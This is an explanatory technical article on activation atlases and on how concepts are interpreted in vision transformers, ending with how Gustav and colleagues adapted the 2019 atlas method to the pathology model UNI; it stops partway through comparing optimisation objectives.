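# Activation atlases and concept-level interpretation of vision transformers

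## Vision transformers, activations and concepts

An activation atlas is a map of what one layer of an image model represents. Researchers run many images through the model, record the numbers the layer computes, arrange these records in two dimensions so that similar ones are close together, and generate a picture for each region of the map. The method dates from 2019 and was first applied to a convolutional network, then the usual kind of image model. Vision transformers, which cut an image into squares and process them roughly as a language model processes words, have since replaced convolutional networks in much of computer vision. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, applied the method to a transformer for microscope images of tissue and had four pathologists label the generated pictures. Reading such a map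 requires some knowledge of what a layer computes and some care with the words "concept" and "separability", which researchers use in quite different senses.

### One image through twelve blocks

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the vision transformer (ViT). Their ViT-Base has 12 repeated units, which the literature calls blocks or layers. Suppose it receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into patches 16 pixels wide. The number of patches is

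$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2} = \frac{224 \times 224}{16^2} = 196,$$

a grid of 14 by 14. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and a learned linear map turns these into 768 new numbers. (That the two counts match is a coincidence. The larger ViT-Large turns the same 768 values into 1,024.) The model then adds a learned position vector, since otherwise it would have no record of where in the photograph the patch came from.

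The resulting vectors are the patch tokens. The model puts one extra vector, the class token, in front of them. The class token starts out identical for every image and accumulates information about the whole image as it passes through the model. The full sequence has 197 tokens of 768 numbers each.

Every block then does two things. In self-attention, each token takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, with weights that depend on what the tokens contain. A small two-layer network (an MLP) then processes each token on its own. Both steps add their result to the vector that was already there:

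$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell .$$

Here MSA is the attention step, LN rescales each vector, and $\ell$ runs from 1 to 12. Dosovitskiy and colleagues call the additions residual connections, others call them skip connections, and interpretability researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Each block adds to the previous block's output instead of replacing it, so the final vector is the starting vector plus 24 contributions, two from each block. A classifier then uses only the class token's final vector.

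An activation is the vector at one layer for one token of one image. With 197 tokens and 12 layers, each image yields 2,364 activations, or about 1.8 million numbers, so any analysis has to pick a few activations.

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) trained models with the skip connections missing from one block. The layers before that block bore little resemblance to the layers after it, so neighbouring layers normally share much of their content because of the skip connections. They also compared the size of the vector that passes straight through each block with the size of what the block adds to the running sum. In the first half of a ViT-Base, the class token passed through mostly unchanged while the blocks rewrote the patch tokens, and in the second half the reverse happened. A class token from an early layer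 has therefore probably absorbed little of the image, which matters for the pathology atlases because Gustav and colleagues built them from class tokens.

### How this differs from a convolutional network

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. A unit in an early layer depends only on a small window of pixels, and the window widens with depth, so the architecture forces the network to start with local detail. In a transformer, any patch can use information from any other, starting in the first block.

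Each attention step in a vision transformer has several parallel heads, and Raghu and colleagues measured how far across the image each head attends. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to nearby patches and others to the whole image. In the highest layers, all of them attended across the whole image. Large models needed a lot of training data to learn local heads. Those trained only on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, did not learn to attend locally in their early layers and performed much worse than models trained on 300 million images.

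The same team compared layers across architectures and found that the lower half of a ResNet, a standard convolutional network, resembled only about the lowest quarter of a ViT. The middle layers of the two models are therefore not equivalent, and a finding about which layer makes the best atlas for one does not carry over to the other.

Patch tokens also stay tied to their positions in the image, even in the highest layers. When Raghu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on single patch tokens, it did poorly on a standard ViT but well in the higher layers of a variant that averages its final tokens instead of using a class token. This suggests that a late-layer patch token does not summarize the whole image, at least when the training loss uses only the class token.

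### Which token, and which layer number

Some newer models also have register tokens. *DINO-QPM* (2026) recounts earlier work that found that certain patch tokens in featureless areas grow unusually large, apparently because the model stores information about the whole image in them. Registers are spare vectors that can hold this information instead, and analysts usually discard them. For example, one version of DINOv3 outputs a class token, several registers and the patch tokens, and *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) keeps only the patch tokens. Swin Transformer v2 has no class token, so *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) averages its final patch tokens to represent an image.

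Layer numbering is inconsistent between papers and sometimes within one. Dosovitskiy and colleagues number the blocks from 1 and reserve 0 for the input vectors. Gustav and colleagues refer to "layer 14 of 24" in their text but number the layers 0 to 23 in their supplementary figures, so their preferred layer could be either the fourteenth or the fifteenth block. Papers also measure activations at different points inside the block. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) use the output of each block's final MLP layer. Taken before the residual addition, that output is the block's own contribution rather than the accumulated vector.

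### Four ways of training the same architecture

What the 768 numbers encode depends heavily on how the model is trained. Four training methods recur in the research on concepts.

Supervised training uses class labels. The model takes a photograph as input, a classifier on the class token predicts a label such as "zebra" or "violin", and training adjusts all the weights to reduce the error.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text. One network encodes the images and another encodes the text. For each batch of N image-text pairs, training raises the similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones (*Machine Learning for Brain Disorders*, 2023). Captions mention activities, settings and brand names as well as objects, so representing these too can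 help the model match images with text.

DINO, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), trains without labels or text. A "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network on different crops of the same image. The teacher receives only two large crops, while the student also receives small ones, so the student must infer something about the whole from a part. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's past weights. The outputs being matched are computed from each network's class token.

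In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) train a masked autoencoder (MAE) by hiding 75% of an image's patches (147 of 196) and having the model reconstruct their pixels. The main network processes only the 49 visible patches. A smaller decoder then does the reconstruction, and the researchers discard it after training. The training signal comes through the patch tokens, unlike in the standard forms of the other three methods.

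UNI, the model behind the pathology atlases, combines two of these ideas. In *A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) trained a ViT-Large, with 24 blocks and 1,024 numbers per token, on about 100 million images from 100,426 tissue slides. They used DINOv2, a successor to DINO that still matches views through the class token but also trains the student to predict the teacher's patch tokens at masked positions. (Pathologists also call an image cut from a slide a "patch", but here the word means a 16-pixel square inside that image.) Models of this size are still common. *Growing to See* (2026), for example, trains a DINOv3 model with the same depth and width.

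Gustav and colleagues kept UNI's weights fixed and trained only a linear layer on top to classify tissue or cancer types. None of UNI's 24 blocks was trained on tissue labels, so if the activations for tumour and muscle occupy different regions at some layer, the labels did not cause that separation.

### What counts as a concept

A concept is, loosely, a visual pattern that a model represents consistently, such as stripes, dog muzzles or dense clumps of lymphocytes. Researchers need a more precise definition to find a concept in a table of activations, and they use at least four.

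In an activation atlas, a concept is the mean of all activations that fall into one cell of a grid laid over the two-dimensional map. The grid determines where one concept ends and the next begins, so concepts in this sense have no natural boundaries.

Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalars*, look for clusters instead. They compress the 768 numbers to at most 50 with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together, and then search for dense groups of points surrounded by sparse regions. These clusters can have any shape, and points in the sparse regions count as noise and belong to no cluster. An activation can also belong to several clusters to different degrees.

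A concept can also be a direction in activation space, which might have 768 dimensions. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. One activation can extend along many such directions at once, which neither a grid cell nor a plain cluster allows. This approach assumes that concepts combine by addition, which Vielhaben and colleagues consider hard to verify and controversial.

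Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for finding such directions, mostly in language models so far. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes an activation $x$, computes a much longer list of non-negative numbers $f$, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i .$$

Training minimizes the error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ and, in the basic version, also penalizes the sum of the absolute values of $f$'s entries, which pushes most of them to zero. The autoencoder must therefore describe each activation with a few directions $d_i$ from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature and interpret it by looking at the images on which its $f_i$ is largest.

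The simplest definition uses single neurons, each of which is one position in the list of numbers. Dorszewski and colleagues examine 768 neurons in each of 12 blocks, for one architecture trained in four ways. For each neuron, they find the images that activate it most and use CLIP to choose the best-fitting word from a list of 20,000. Neurons don't have to be searched for, but a neuron does not necessarily correspond to one pattern. In a user study they cite, about 20 to 30% of neurons had no simple description.

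These definitions can give different concept counts for the same layer. If ten neurons all respond to green, counting neurons gives ten green units, a sparse autoencoder might find one green direction, and clustering might produce no green group because the green patches are split among groups for leaves, frogs and snooker tables. Counts of "concepts per layer" are therefore not comparable between studies that use different definitions.

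### Separability and specialisation

Separability is the extent to which activations of different concepts or classes occupy distinct regions at a given layer. Researchers measure it in at least three ways.

One way is to colour the points on a two-dimensional map by class and see whether the colours form islands. Gustav and colleagues mostly use the word in this sense. Another way, which needs no labels, is to score clusters in the activation space itself, or in a moderately compressed version of it, by comparing how dense the groups are with how sparse the space is between them. The third way is to train a simple classifier on the activations and report its accuracy on new images. This classifier is usually linear, and is then called a linear probe.

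A layer can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, suppose the activations of two tissue classes differ in only one of 768 numbers, where the classes average 0 and 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 767 numbers vary independently of each other and of the class, with a standard deviation of 1. A linear probe with its threshold at 1 makes almost no mistakes, because the threshold is ten standard deviations from either average. But the squared distance between two random activations averages about 1,534 within a class and 1,538 between classes, with a standard deviation of about 78. Any method that relies on overall distances, such as clustering or map-making, will therefore miss the classes.

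The reverse also happens. A layer might sort tissue images by how dark the stain is. The islands would be well separated and the cluster score high, but each island would contain equal parts tumour and healthy tissue.

Real models show milder versions of this. Caron and colleagues scored the same fixed activations with a linear classifier and with a nearest-neighbour vote, which depends directly on distances. On a small ViT, MoCo-v2 beat BYOL with the linear classifier, 72.7% to 71.4%, but lost to it on nearest neighbours, 64.4% to 66.6%. In the supervised model that Vielhaben and colleagues studied, whether the late layers were "more separable" also depended on the measure. The clusters matched the class labels much better from layer 10 of 12 onwards, and their density score was high. Yet from layer 8 the compressed version reproduced the original distances much less faithfully, and repeated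 runs of the clustering agreed less with each other.

A layer's specialisation is how narrow the patterns are that its units or regions respond to. A neuron that responds to the heads of wading birds is more specialised than one that responds to anything red. He and colleagues instead call late layers specialised when they serve the training task (in their case, rebuilding pixels) at the expense of other uses. Such a layer need not contain any units that respond to narrow patterns.

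More specialised units do not necessarily make classes easier to separate on a map. If a layer starts to distinguish a dozen growth patterns of one tumour, its units respond to narrower features than before, but the tumour may appear on the map as a dozen clusters with other tissue between them. A linear probe might still identify the tumour easily.

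## How an activation atlas is built

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues made the first activation atlases in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). They used InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They took one activation from each of a million photographs and labelled each cell of the map with the class it supports most. Most of the techniques they combined already existed. Their new step was to average activations from many images before generating the pictures, which gave an overview of a whole layer.

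### What single neurons and single images left out

By 2019, researchers could make a picture of what a neuron responds to. They started from random noise, computed how a small change in each pixel would change the neuron's output, adjusted the image to increase that output, and repeated this many times. *Feature Visualization* (2017) contains many such pictures for InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Some neurons responded to a coherent idea, such as balls of various kinds, but others did not. One responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, so a single neuron may be the wrong unit to study.

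There are far too many combinations of neurons to make a picture for each one. The layer that Carter and colleagues discuss most has 512 neurons. Even if each could only be on or off, there would be 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, combinations. *Feature Visualization* reports that random combinations often gave interpretable pictures, though less often than single neurons did, and that nobody knew how to pick out the meaningful ones.

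One solution is to use only the combinations that occur when the network processes a real photograph. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) does this for one photograph at a time, generating a picture for each position in it. A reader can see that the network has detected a floppy ear in one position and a snout in another. But each view covers only one photograph, and nobody can learn what a layer represents by going through a million of them. The article also describes a way to merge neurons and positions into a few groups, which makes one image easier to understand, but the groups must be recomputed for each image.

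In *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes*, Karpathy had already mapped 50,000 ImageNet photographs at once. He extracted 4,096 numbers for each photograph from a late layer of a convolutional network, then used t-SNE to place photographs with similar numbers close together. The map shows which photographs the network treats as similar, but not why. Two photographs of dogs on grass might be close together because of the dogs or because of the grass.

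An atlas keeps the map but replaces the photographs with generated images showing what the layer's activations for them have in common. Carter and colleagues compare neurons to letters, noting that the ways letters commonly combine into words reveal more about English than the 26 letters alone.

*Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (Gilboa and Gur-Ari, 2019) provides some independent evidence that combinations of neurons can be readable even when single neurons are not. It compares two convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, one with 20 neurons in its second-to-last layer and one with 2,048. Both reached 99.0% accuracy. In the narrow network, pictures of single neurons looked about as much like digits as the atlas pictures did. In the wide one, pictures of randomly chosen neurons were unreadable, while the atlas showed clear digits and even separated styles of writing them,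 such as 4s with a closed top. When the networks were trained on digits shifted sideways by varying amounts, the wide network's map, unlike the narrow one's, arranged each digit in a ring, where position corresponded to the size of the shift.

Control atlases made from the raw pixels were harder to read, so the clarity did not come from the digits alone. However, readability was judged by eye, and the networks were small and the images simple.

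### From a million photographs to a grid of averages

InceptionV1 contains nine modules, which *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) numbers 3a to 5b. Carter and colleagues call the modules' outputs mixed3a to mixed5b and treat each as a layer. At mixed4c, roughly the middle of the network, the output is a 14 by 14 grid with 512 numbers at each position. One photograph therefore yields 196 activations, as many as a ViT-Base has patch tokens.

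Carter and colleagues keep only one of these activations per photograph, at a random position away from the edges, where boundary effects distort the values. They use a million photographs, about three-quarters of the ImageNet training set, and so collect a million activations. A random position often falls on the background, so the atlas maps parts of images rather than whole images. Large areas of the mixed4c atlas show water, sand, foliage and floors, although few ImageNet classes correspond to them.

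Carter and colleagues next place these 512-number vectors on a plane, mostly using UMAP, though they consider t-SNE a reasonable alternative. UMAP links each activation to its nearest neighbours and then arranges the points so that linked ones stay close. *Simple Activation Atlas*, a notebook that reproduces the method on a smaller scale, uses 100,000 activations from mixed4c and links each one to 20 neighbours. It measures similarity by the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths, so a faint patch of fur and a strong one can be neighbours.

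The code also limits the influence of outliers. Along each axis, it finds the range that contains the middle 98% of the points, widens it a little, and moves any point outside that range to the border. A cell on the edge of the map may therefore contain activations that have little in common except being far from everything else.

The notebook then divides the map into a 20 by 20 grid, with an average of 250 activations per cell. Some cells are crowded and others nearly empty, and the code leaves a cell blank if it holds 10 or fewer activations. In the published atlases, the size of a cell's picture can reflect how many activations the cell contains.

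For each remaining cell, the code averages the original 512-number vectors. It uses the two-dimensional coordinates only to group the activations and to place the finished picture.

### From an average to a picture

Feature inversion turns each average back into an image. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, developed this approach for convolutional networks. Given a target activation $\Phi_0$, they look for the image $x$ that minimizes

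$$\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi_0 \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the activation that the image produces and $R(x)$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ too much. The solution is not unique. From one set of 1,000 numbers near the end of a network, they generated five visibly different images that the network treats as practically equivalent.

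Carter and colleagues use a different objective. Let $v$ be the average activation of a cell and $h$ the activation that the image under construction produces at one position. The usual way to visualize a direction is to maximize the dot product $h \cdot v$. They instead maximize

$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert)^{n}} = (h \cdot v)\,\cos^n\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $v$. The right-hand form is easier to read: it is the dot product times a penalty for pointing the wrong way.

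In a layer with two neurons, with target $v = (1, 0)$ and $n = 2$, an image that produces $h = (3, 0)$ has a dot product of 3 and an angle of zero, so it scores 3. An image that produces $h = (3, 4)$ also has a dot product of 3, because the target's second component is zero. But its length is 5, so the cosine is 3/5 and the score falls to 3 × 0.36 = 1.08. With the dot product alone, the optimizer could fill the picture with whatever excites the second neuron without lowering the score. The angle term penalizes this. The notebook uses the fourth power, which would reduce the second image's score to about 0.39.

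The notebook also sets a minimum of 0.1 for the cosine term. When the cosine is below that, the objective becomes a small multiple of the plain dot product. This probably helps at the start, when the image is noise and its activation points far from the target direction, because the fourth power of a tiny cosine would give the optimizer almost no gradient.

This objective still depends on the length of $h$. With the same target, $(1, 0)$, $h = (6, 0)$ scores 6, twice as much as $(3, 0)$, although neither matches the target. The optimizer therefore tends to produce an exaggerated version of the cell's average, with the right mixture of patterns but each one too strong. Squared distance, which Gustav and colleagues use for their pathology atlases, is smallest when both direction and length match exactly.

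Carter and colleagues also whiten the activations, which means rescaling the space so that directions with generally large values don't dominate. They report that this improves the pictures but that they don't fully understand why. In the notebook, whitening multiplies the cell average by the inverse of a matrix that records how large the neurons' values typically are and how they vary together. For example, if one neuron has an average squared value of 100 and another has 1, then ignoring any correlation between them, a cell average of (10, 2) becomes (0.1, 2). The target shifts from mostly the first neuron, which is at its usual level in this cell, to mostly the second, which is at twice its usual level. A whitened picture therefore emphasizes what is unusual about a cell, and patterns that are present nearly everywhere in the layer may hardly appear.

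Without further constraints, the optimizer produces fine-grained noise that strongly activates the network but looks meaningless to a person. *Feature Visualization* relates this noise to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that fool a classifier. The main remedy in the atlas is to shift, rescale and rotate the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the network after these changes build up. The notebook does this for 512 steps, with rotations of up to 20 degrees. It also represents the image by its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, which makes the optimization easier. How natural the images look therefore depends partly on the researcher's choices, not only on the network.

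### Which class a cell supports

The pictures alone do not indicate what the network does with a pattern. Carter and colleagues therefore compute an attribution for every sampled activation and every class, using the rule from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*:

$$a_c(h) = h \cdot \nabla_h\, \mathrm{logit}_c .$$

The logit is the network's score for class $c$ before it converts scores into probabilities. The gradient $\nabla_h\,\mathrm{logit}_c$ has one entry per neuron, the rate at which the score changes with that neuron's value. Multiplying each neuron's value by its rate and adding up the products estimates how much the activation contributed to the score. This estimate treats the rest of the network as linear.

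A cell's label comes from averaging the attributions of its members. Suppose a pure cell has two activations of the same kind, (4, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 1), and the gradient is (1, −1, 2) for both. Their attributions are 4 + 0 + 2 = 6 and 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, which average to 5. Averaging the activations first gives (3, 0, 1), whose attribution is 3 + 0 + 2 = 5 as well.

The two calculations are only guaranteed to agree when the gradient is the same for all members. Suppose the second activation comes from a photograph where the gradient is (3, −1, 0). Its attribution is then 6, and so is the average over the cell. But the average activation (3, 0, 1) multiplied by the average gradient (2, −1, 1) gives 7. In general, if $g_i$ is the gradient for activation $h_i$ and bars denote averages over the $m$ members of a cell,

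$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i h_i \cdot g_i = \bar h \cdot \bar g + \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)\cdot(g_i - \bar g).$$

The last term measures whether a pattern tends to be stronger in activations where it matters more to the class. In the example, the term is −1 because the first neuron is more active in the photograph where it matters less.

At mixed5b, the last of the nine modules, the gradient is constant. In the architecture of Szegedy and colleagues, the trained network computes the class scores by averaging mixed5b's 49 positions and applying one linear layer (dropout is inactive after training). The gradient for a class is therefore that class's weights divided by 49, at every position of every photograph, and the attribution is exactly what the activation adds to the score. Four more modules follow mixed4c, so the effect of a patch of sand there on the "sandbar" score can depend on whether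 there is water next to it.

Carter and colleagues, and later Gustav and colleagues, average the attributions. This makes sense because a cell's average activation did not come from any photograph, so it has no surroundings and no gradient of its own. Feeding the generated picture to the network would measure the effect of the picture, not of the activations it represents.

However, averaging can hide a pattern's effect. If a pattern raises a class score by 5 in half of the photographs and lowers it by 5 in the other half, its average attribution is zero, even though it matters in every photograph. Carter and colleagues observe that average attributions are very small in early layers and that the top classes there are fairly arbitrary, because a texture has no consistent effect on the output without its context. The exact gradient is also noisy where it passes through InceptionV1's max-pooling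 steps, which pass on only the largest of several neighbouring values. Carter and colleagues smooth the gradient by spreading it over all the neighbouring values in proportion to their size, so the gradient in the formula is itself approximate.

The labels are also easy to misread because each one names the class whose score the activation raises most, and that class may not appear in the picture. In the water region of the mixed4c atlas, the labels include "starfish", "stingray", "lakeside" and "hippopotamus". The pictures there contain no animals, but open water raises the scores of animals that live in it.

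### Atlases for a single class

A full atlas contains far more than is needed to understand one class. Carter and colleagues first tried fading out each cell in proportion to how little it contributes to the chosen class. For "fireboat" at layer mixed4d, this left regions of windows, cranes and water visible. Fading preserves each region's position relative to everything else the layer represents, but it leaves most of the map empty.

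A class activation atlas instead drops the irrelevant activations before the projection and makes a new map from the rest. The authors preferred t-SNE to UMAP here and suspect it worked better because the remaining data are much sparser. They describe two ways to choose which activations to keep.

The strongest-class filter keeps an activation if it supports the chosen class more than any other class. This includes activations with a weak effect, such as backgrounds. The magnitude filter keeps an activation if its attribution to the chosen class is large, even if it supports another class more.

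The fireboat's windows support "fireboat" strongly but support "streetcar" even more, so the strongest-class filter would remove them from the fireboat atlas and the magnitude filter would keep them. The strongest-class filter seems better for finding what is distinctive of a class. Finding what the network relies on, including things the class shares with other classes, requires the magnitude filter. Carter and colleagues give the example of fish, which probably support some fish class most of all but can also be strong evidence for "snorkel".

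In a shorter Google post with the same title, Carter (2019) shows several class atlases from InceptionV1. The "red fox" atlas contains pointed ears and white snouts surrounded by red fur, but also woods and snow. The "ibex" atlas has horns, brown fur and rocky hillsides, and the "artichoke" atlas includes purple flowers, presumably the plant's blossoms. An atlas can therefore suggest that a network uses an object's setting as evidence.

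Carter and colleagues also made combined maps for pairs of similar classes. An activation's horizontal position is the difference between its attributions to the two classes, and t-SNE determines only its vertical position. In the map comparing "snorkel" with "scuba diver", the scuba side showed something round, shiny and metallic whose strongest attribution was to "steam locomotive". They took this to mean that the network uses its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks, and they tested such guesses by pasting patches into photographs.

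The same idea works for units inside the network. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) proposes a "feature attribution atlas" for a single feature. The method selects images relevant to that feature and averages attribution vectors instead of activations in each cell. It then feeds the generated pictures back into the network and colours each picture's border according to how strongly the feature responds. The original atlas does not check whether a picture produces the effect its label implies.

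### Limits that the original team reported

An atlas shows only activations that occur in the sample, so an object missing from the sampled images is also missing from the atlas, even if the layer would respond to it. The people in the mixed4c atlas have rather uniform skin colour, which Carter and colleagues suspect reflects the training photographs. They sampled from the training set to see what the network had learned to recognize. They suggest that one could also run an unfamiliar collection of images through a known network to summarize what the collection contains.

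Sample size also matters. The team generally used a million activations but found that 100,000 were often sufficient. They give no measurement for this, and it presumably holds more for common patterns than for rare ones. A pattern that occurs at one in 20,000 sampled positions would supply about 50 activations in a sample of a million, but only about 5 in a sample of 100,000. With the notebook's settings, 5 activations are too few to form their own cell, so the pattern would either disappear or be averaged into a neighbouring cell.

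Choosing the cell size is like choosing the bins of a histogram, and Carter and colleagues say their choice is somewhat arbitrary. Ten unusual activations in a cell of 250 make up 4% of the average, so they will probably not be visible in the picture. Smaller cells would reveal them but produce many more pictures, each based on fewer activations. In some of their interactive atlases, the grid becomes finer as the reader zooms in. They also tried clustering methods such as k-means instead of a grid but found the resulting pictures less interpretable.

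The layout depends on the projection method and its settings, so UMAP and t-SNE can produce different maps from the same activations. The notebook doesn't fix UMAP's random seed, so two runs on the same data may also produce different maps. Readers can trace smooth paths across the flat map, such as the one from water through beaches to rocky cliffs, but Carter and colleagues caution that they don't know what these paths look like in the original 512 dimensions.

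Each layer has its own projection and nothing aligns one atlas with another, so similar patterns appear in unrelated places. A reader who wants to follow "fur" from one layer to the next has to find it again by eye. Comparing models is even harder. The team writes that it is difficult to learn anything from the atlases of two slightly different models, so they consider atlases inadequate for helping researchers improve a model step by step. Without alignment, someone who retrains a network and gets a different-looking atlas also cannot tell from the maps alone whether the network changed or only the layout did.

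A more basic limitation is that an atlas doesn't show how activations are put together. A layer can combine a few hundred neurons in an enormous number of ways, and the atlas shows the combinations that occurred without separating them into parts. If a layer represented "red" and "ball" with separate groups of neurons, the atlas might show a red ball in one cell and a green leaf in another, but not that the same parts could also make a green ball. Carter and colleagues thought that matrix factorization, which splits activations into a small number of reusable parts, might recover some of this structure, but they did not yet know how.

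## Adapting the atlas to a vision transformer

The 2019 method treats a layer as a grid of positions with one vector at each. In a vision transformer, the patch tokens form such a grid, but there is also a class token, and researchers can read either kind at several points inside a block. Turning activations back into pictures is also harder than it was for InceptionV1. Gustav and colleagues had to decide how to handle these differences for UNI, and experiments on other transformers give some idea of the strengths and weaknesses of their choices.

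### Class token or patch tokens

The class token gives one vector per image, so an atlas built from it maps whole images. An image that is half tumour and half muscle becomes a single point. An atlas built from patch tokens maps parts of images, which is closer to the 2019 atlases. The same image could then supply one point to a tumour region of the atlas and another to a muscle region.

Gustav and colleagues used class tokens, which suits their data because each colorectal image has a single label and covers a square of tissue only about 112 micrometres wide. Mapping whole images this way would hide much more in street photographs.

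How much a class token contains depends on the layer. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) cut off a supervised ViT-B/16's class token from the image for the first 11 of its 12 blocks, so the token entering the last block was identical for every photograph. The model still classified 78.6% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, compared with 84.2% normally. They concluded that the class token collects global information mostly in the last block. The experiment shows that the token's earlier content is largely unnecessary for classification, but it doesn't show that this content is absent. Even so, in a model like this, a class-token atlas of a middle layer could miss most of what the layer represents. UNI was trained differently and has 24 blocks, and its middle-layer atlases contain tissue that pathologists recognize, so its class token already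 holds image content in those layers.

Patch tokens have the opposite problem, at the end of the model. In the middle layers of the same ViT-B/16, single features responded to particular parts of a photograph. One in layer 5 was active on the gravel around a lizard but not on the lizard. After the last block, Ghiasi and colleagues applied the model's own classifier, trained for the class token, to one patch token at a time. The classifier was right 75.8% of the time on average and 80.2% at the best position. They inferred that all tokens contain roughly the same information by that point. Raghu and colleagues had found instead that late patch tokens stay tied to their positions.

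A later experiment suggests that both are partly right. Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, replaced 20% of a ViT-B/16's patch tokens with noise before the first block, ran the model, and reconstructed the image from the final patch tokens. The noise appeared only in the corresponding squares of the reconstruction. A final patch token can apparently hold the class of the whole image in some directions and the colours of its own square in others. An atlas of such tokens would group them partly by the image they came from and partly by the content of their own squares, so it would be hard to read as a map of parts.

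Attribution also fails after the last block. The classifier uses only the class token's final vector, so changing a patch token at that point has no effect on any class score. The patch token's gradient is therefore zero, and no cell would get a label.

Some patch tokens are misleading in earlier layers too. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the unusually large tokens in featureless areas to particular neurons, and edits those neurons' activations to get the effect of registers. Such tokens distort cell averages. If 99 tokens have length 50 and one has length 500, that one supplies about 9% of the total length, compared with 1% if all were the same length.

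Removing large tokens may not be enough. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) scores each patch token and checks whether the highest-scoring one lies on the labelled object. Registers reduced the number of large tokens, but irrelevant background tokens could still score highest, so size was not the root cause. *ElasticDino* (2026) describes another artefact, in which patch features vary widely with position even where the image's colour is nearly constant. A patch-token atlas of tissue slides might therefore split empty glass into several regions. The class token avoids this problem but does not show where in the image anything is.

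### Where in the block to read

Ghiasi and colleagues also compared parts of a block by optimising images to raise one number, summed over all patches. When they chose that number from the keys, queries or values, the vectors from which self-attention computes its weights and mixtures, the images were mostly high-frequency noise. But the MLP expands each token from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to 768, and images optimised for the intermediate numbers were readable in all 12 blocks. Their explanation is that the model packs too many patterns into 768 numbers for each number to have a clear meaning, while the wider space leaves room to separate them.

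This is a good reason to avoid 768-number vectors when visualizing single neurons, but a weaker one for an atlas, which averages whole vectors. A combination of entries can be meaningful even if no single entry is. Gustav and colleagues take the class token from the layer's output. That vector includes what earlier blocks contributed, whereas the MLP's intermediate numbers reflect only one block's computation. Vectors from adjacent layers therefore overlap. Ghiasi and colleagues note that, because of the skip connections, pictures of the same entry in different layers can look alike. Similar atlases from adjacent layers are therefore weak evidence that the model computes the same thing twice.

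### The recipe for UNI

Gustav and colleagues trained four linear classifiers on top of the frozen UNI. One distinguishes nine colorectal tissue classes, using 100,000 images from 86 slides. The other three distinguish cancer types from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and each covers a different set of up to eleven types. Accuracy was 92% for tissue and between 82% and 86% for cancer types. They used five training runs per task to estimate performance, but made the pictures from only one to limit computation.

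For each atlas, they ran the training images through the model without random changes and recorded the class token at the chosen layer, usually layer 14 of 24. The remaining steps follow the 2019 method, with different settings:

| | Carter and colleagues, InceptionV1 | Gustav and colleagues, UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | One random position per photograph | Class token of each image |
| Length at the main layer | 512 | 1,024 |
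| Projection | Mostly UMAP | t-SNE |
| Grid | 20 × 20 in the notebook | 10 × 10 for tissue, 20 × 20 for cancer types |
| Objective | Dot product weighted by angle | Squared distance |
| Image parameters | Spatial frequencies | Spatial frequencies |
| Steps | 512 in the notebook | 8,192 |

When four-fifths of the colorectal images are used for training, a tissue cell holds about 800 images on average. Each cell's average should therefore be stable, but it can combine images that differ a lot.

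Because the UNI backbone is frozen, training the classifier on other labels would not change the vectors at layer 14. With the same images and the same t-SNE run, the map and the pictures would also stay the same. Only the attributions would differ, because their gradients start at the trained classifier and pass back through UNI's remaining blocks. The labels also determined which images went into each set for the cancer atlases, which is partly why a map of five cancer types differs from a map of eleven.

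### Squared distance and the 2019 objective

With $v$ again for a cell's average and $h$ for the generated image's activation, expanding the squared distance shows how it relates to the angle-weighted dot product of 2019:

$$\lVert h - v \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 - 2\,h\cdot v + \lVert v \rVert^2 .$$

The middle term rewards a large dot product, as the 2019 objective does, but the first term penalizes length. For a fixed angle $\theta$ below 90 degrees between $h$ and the target $v$, the loss is lowest when $h$ has length $\lVert v \rVert \cos\theta$, which leaves a loss of $\lVert v \rVert^2 \sin^2\theta$. A smaller angle reduces this remaining loss, while making $h$ longer increases it.

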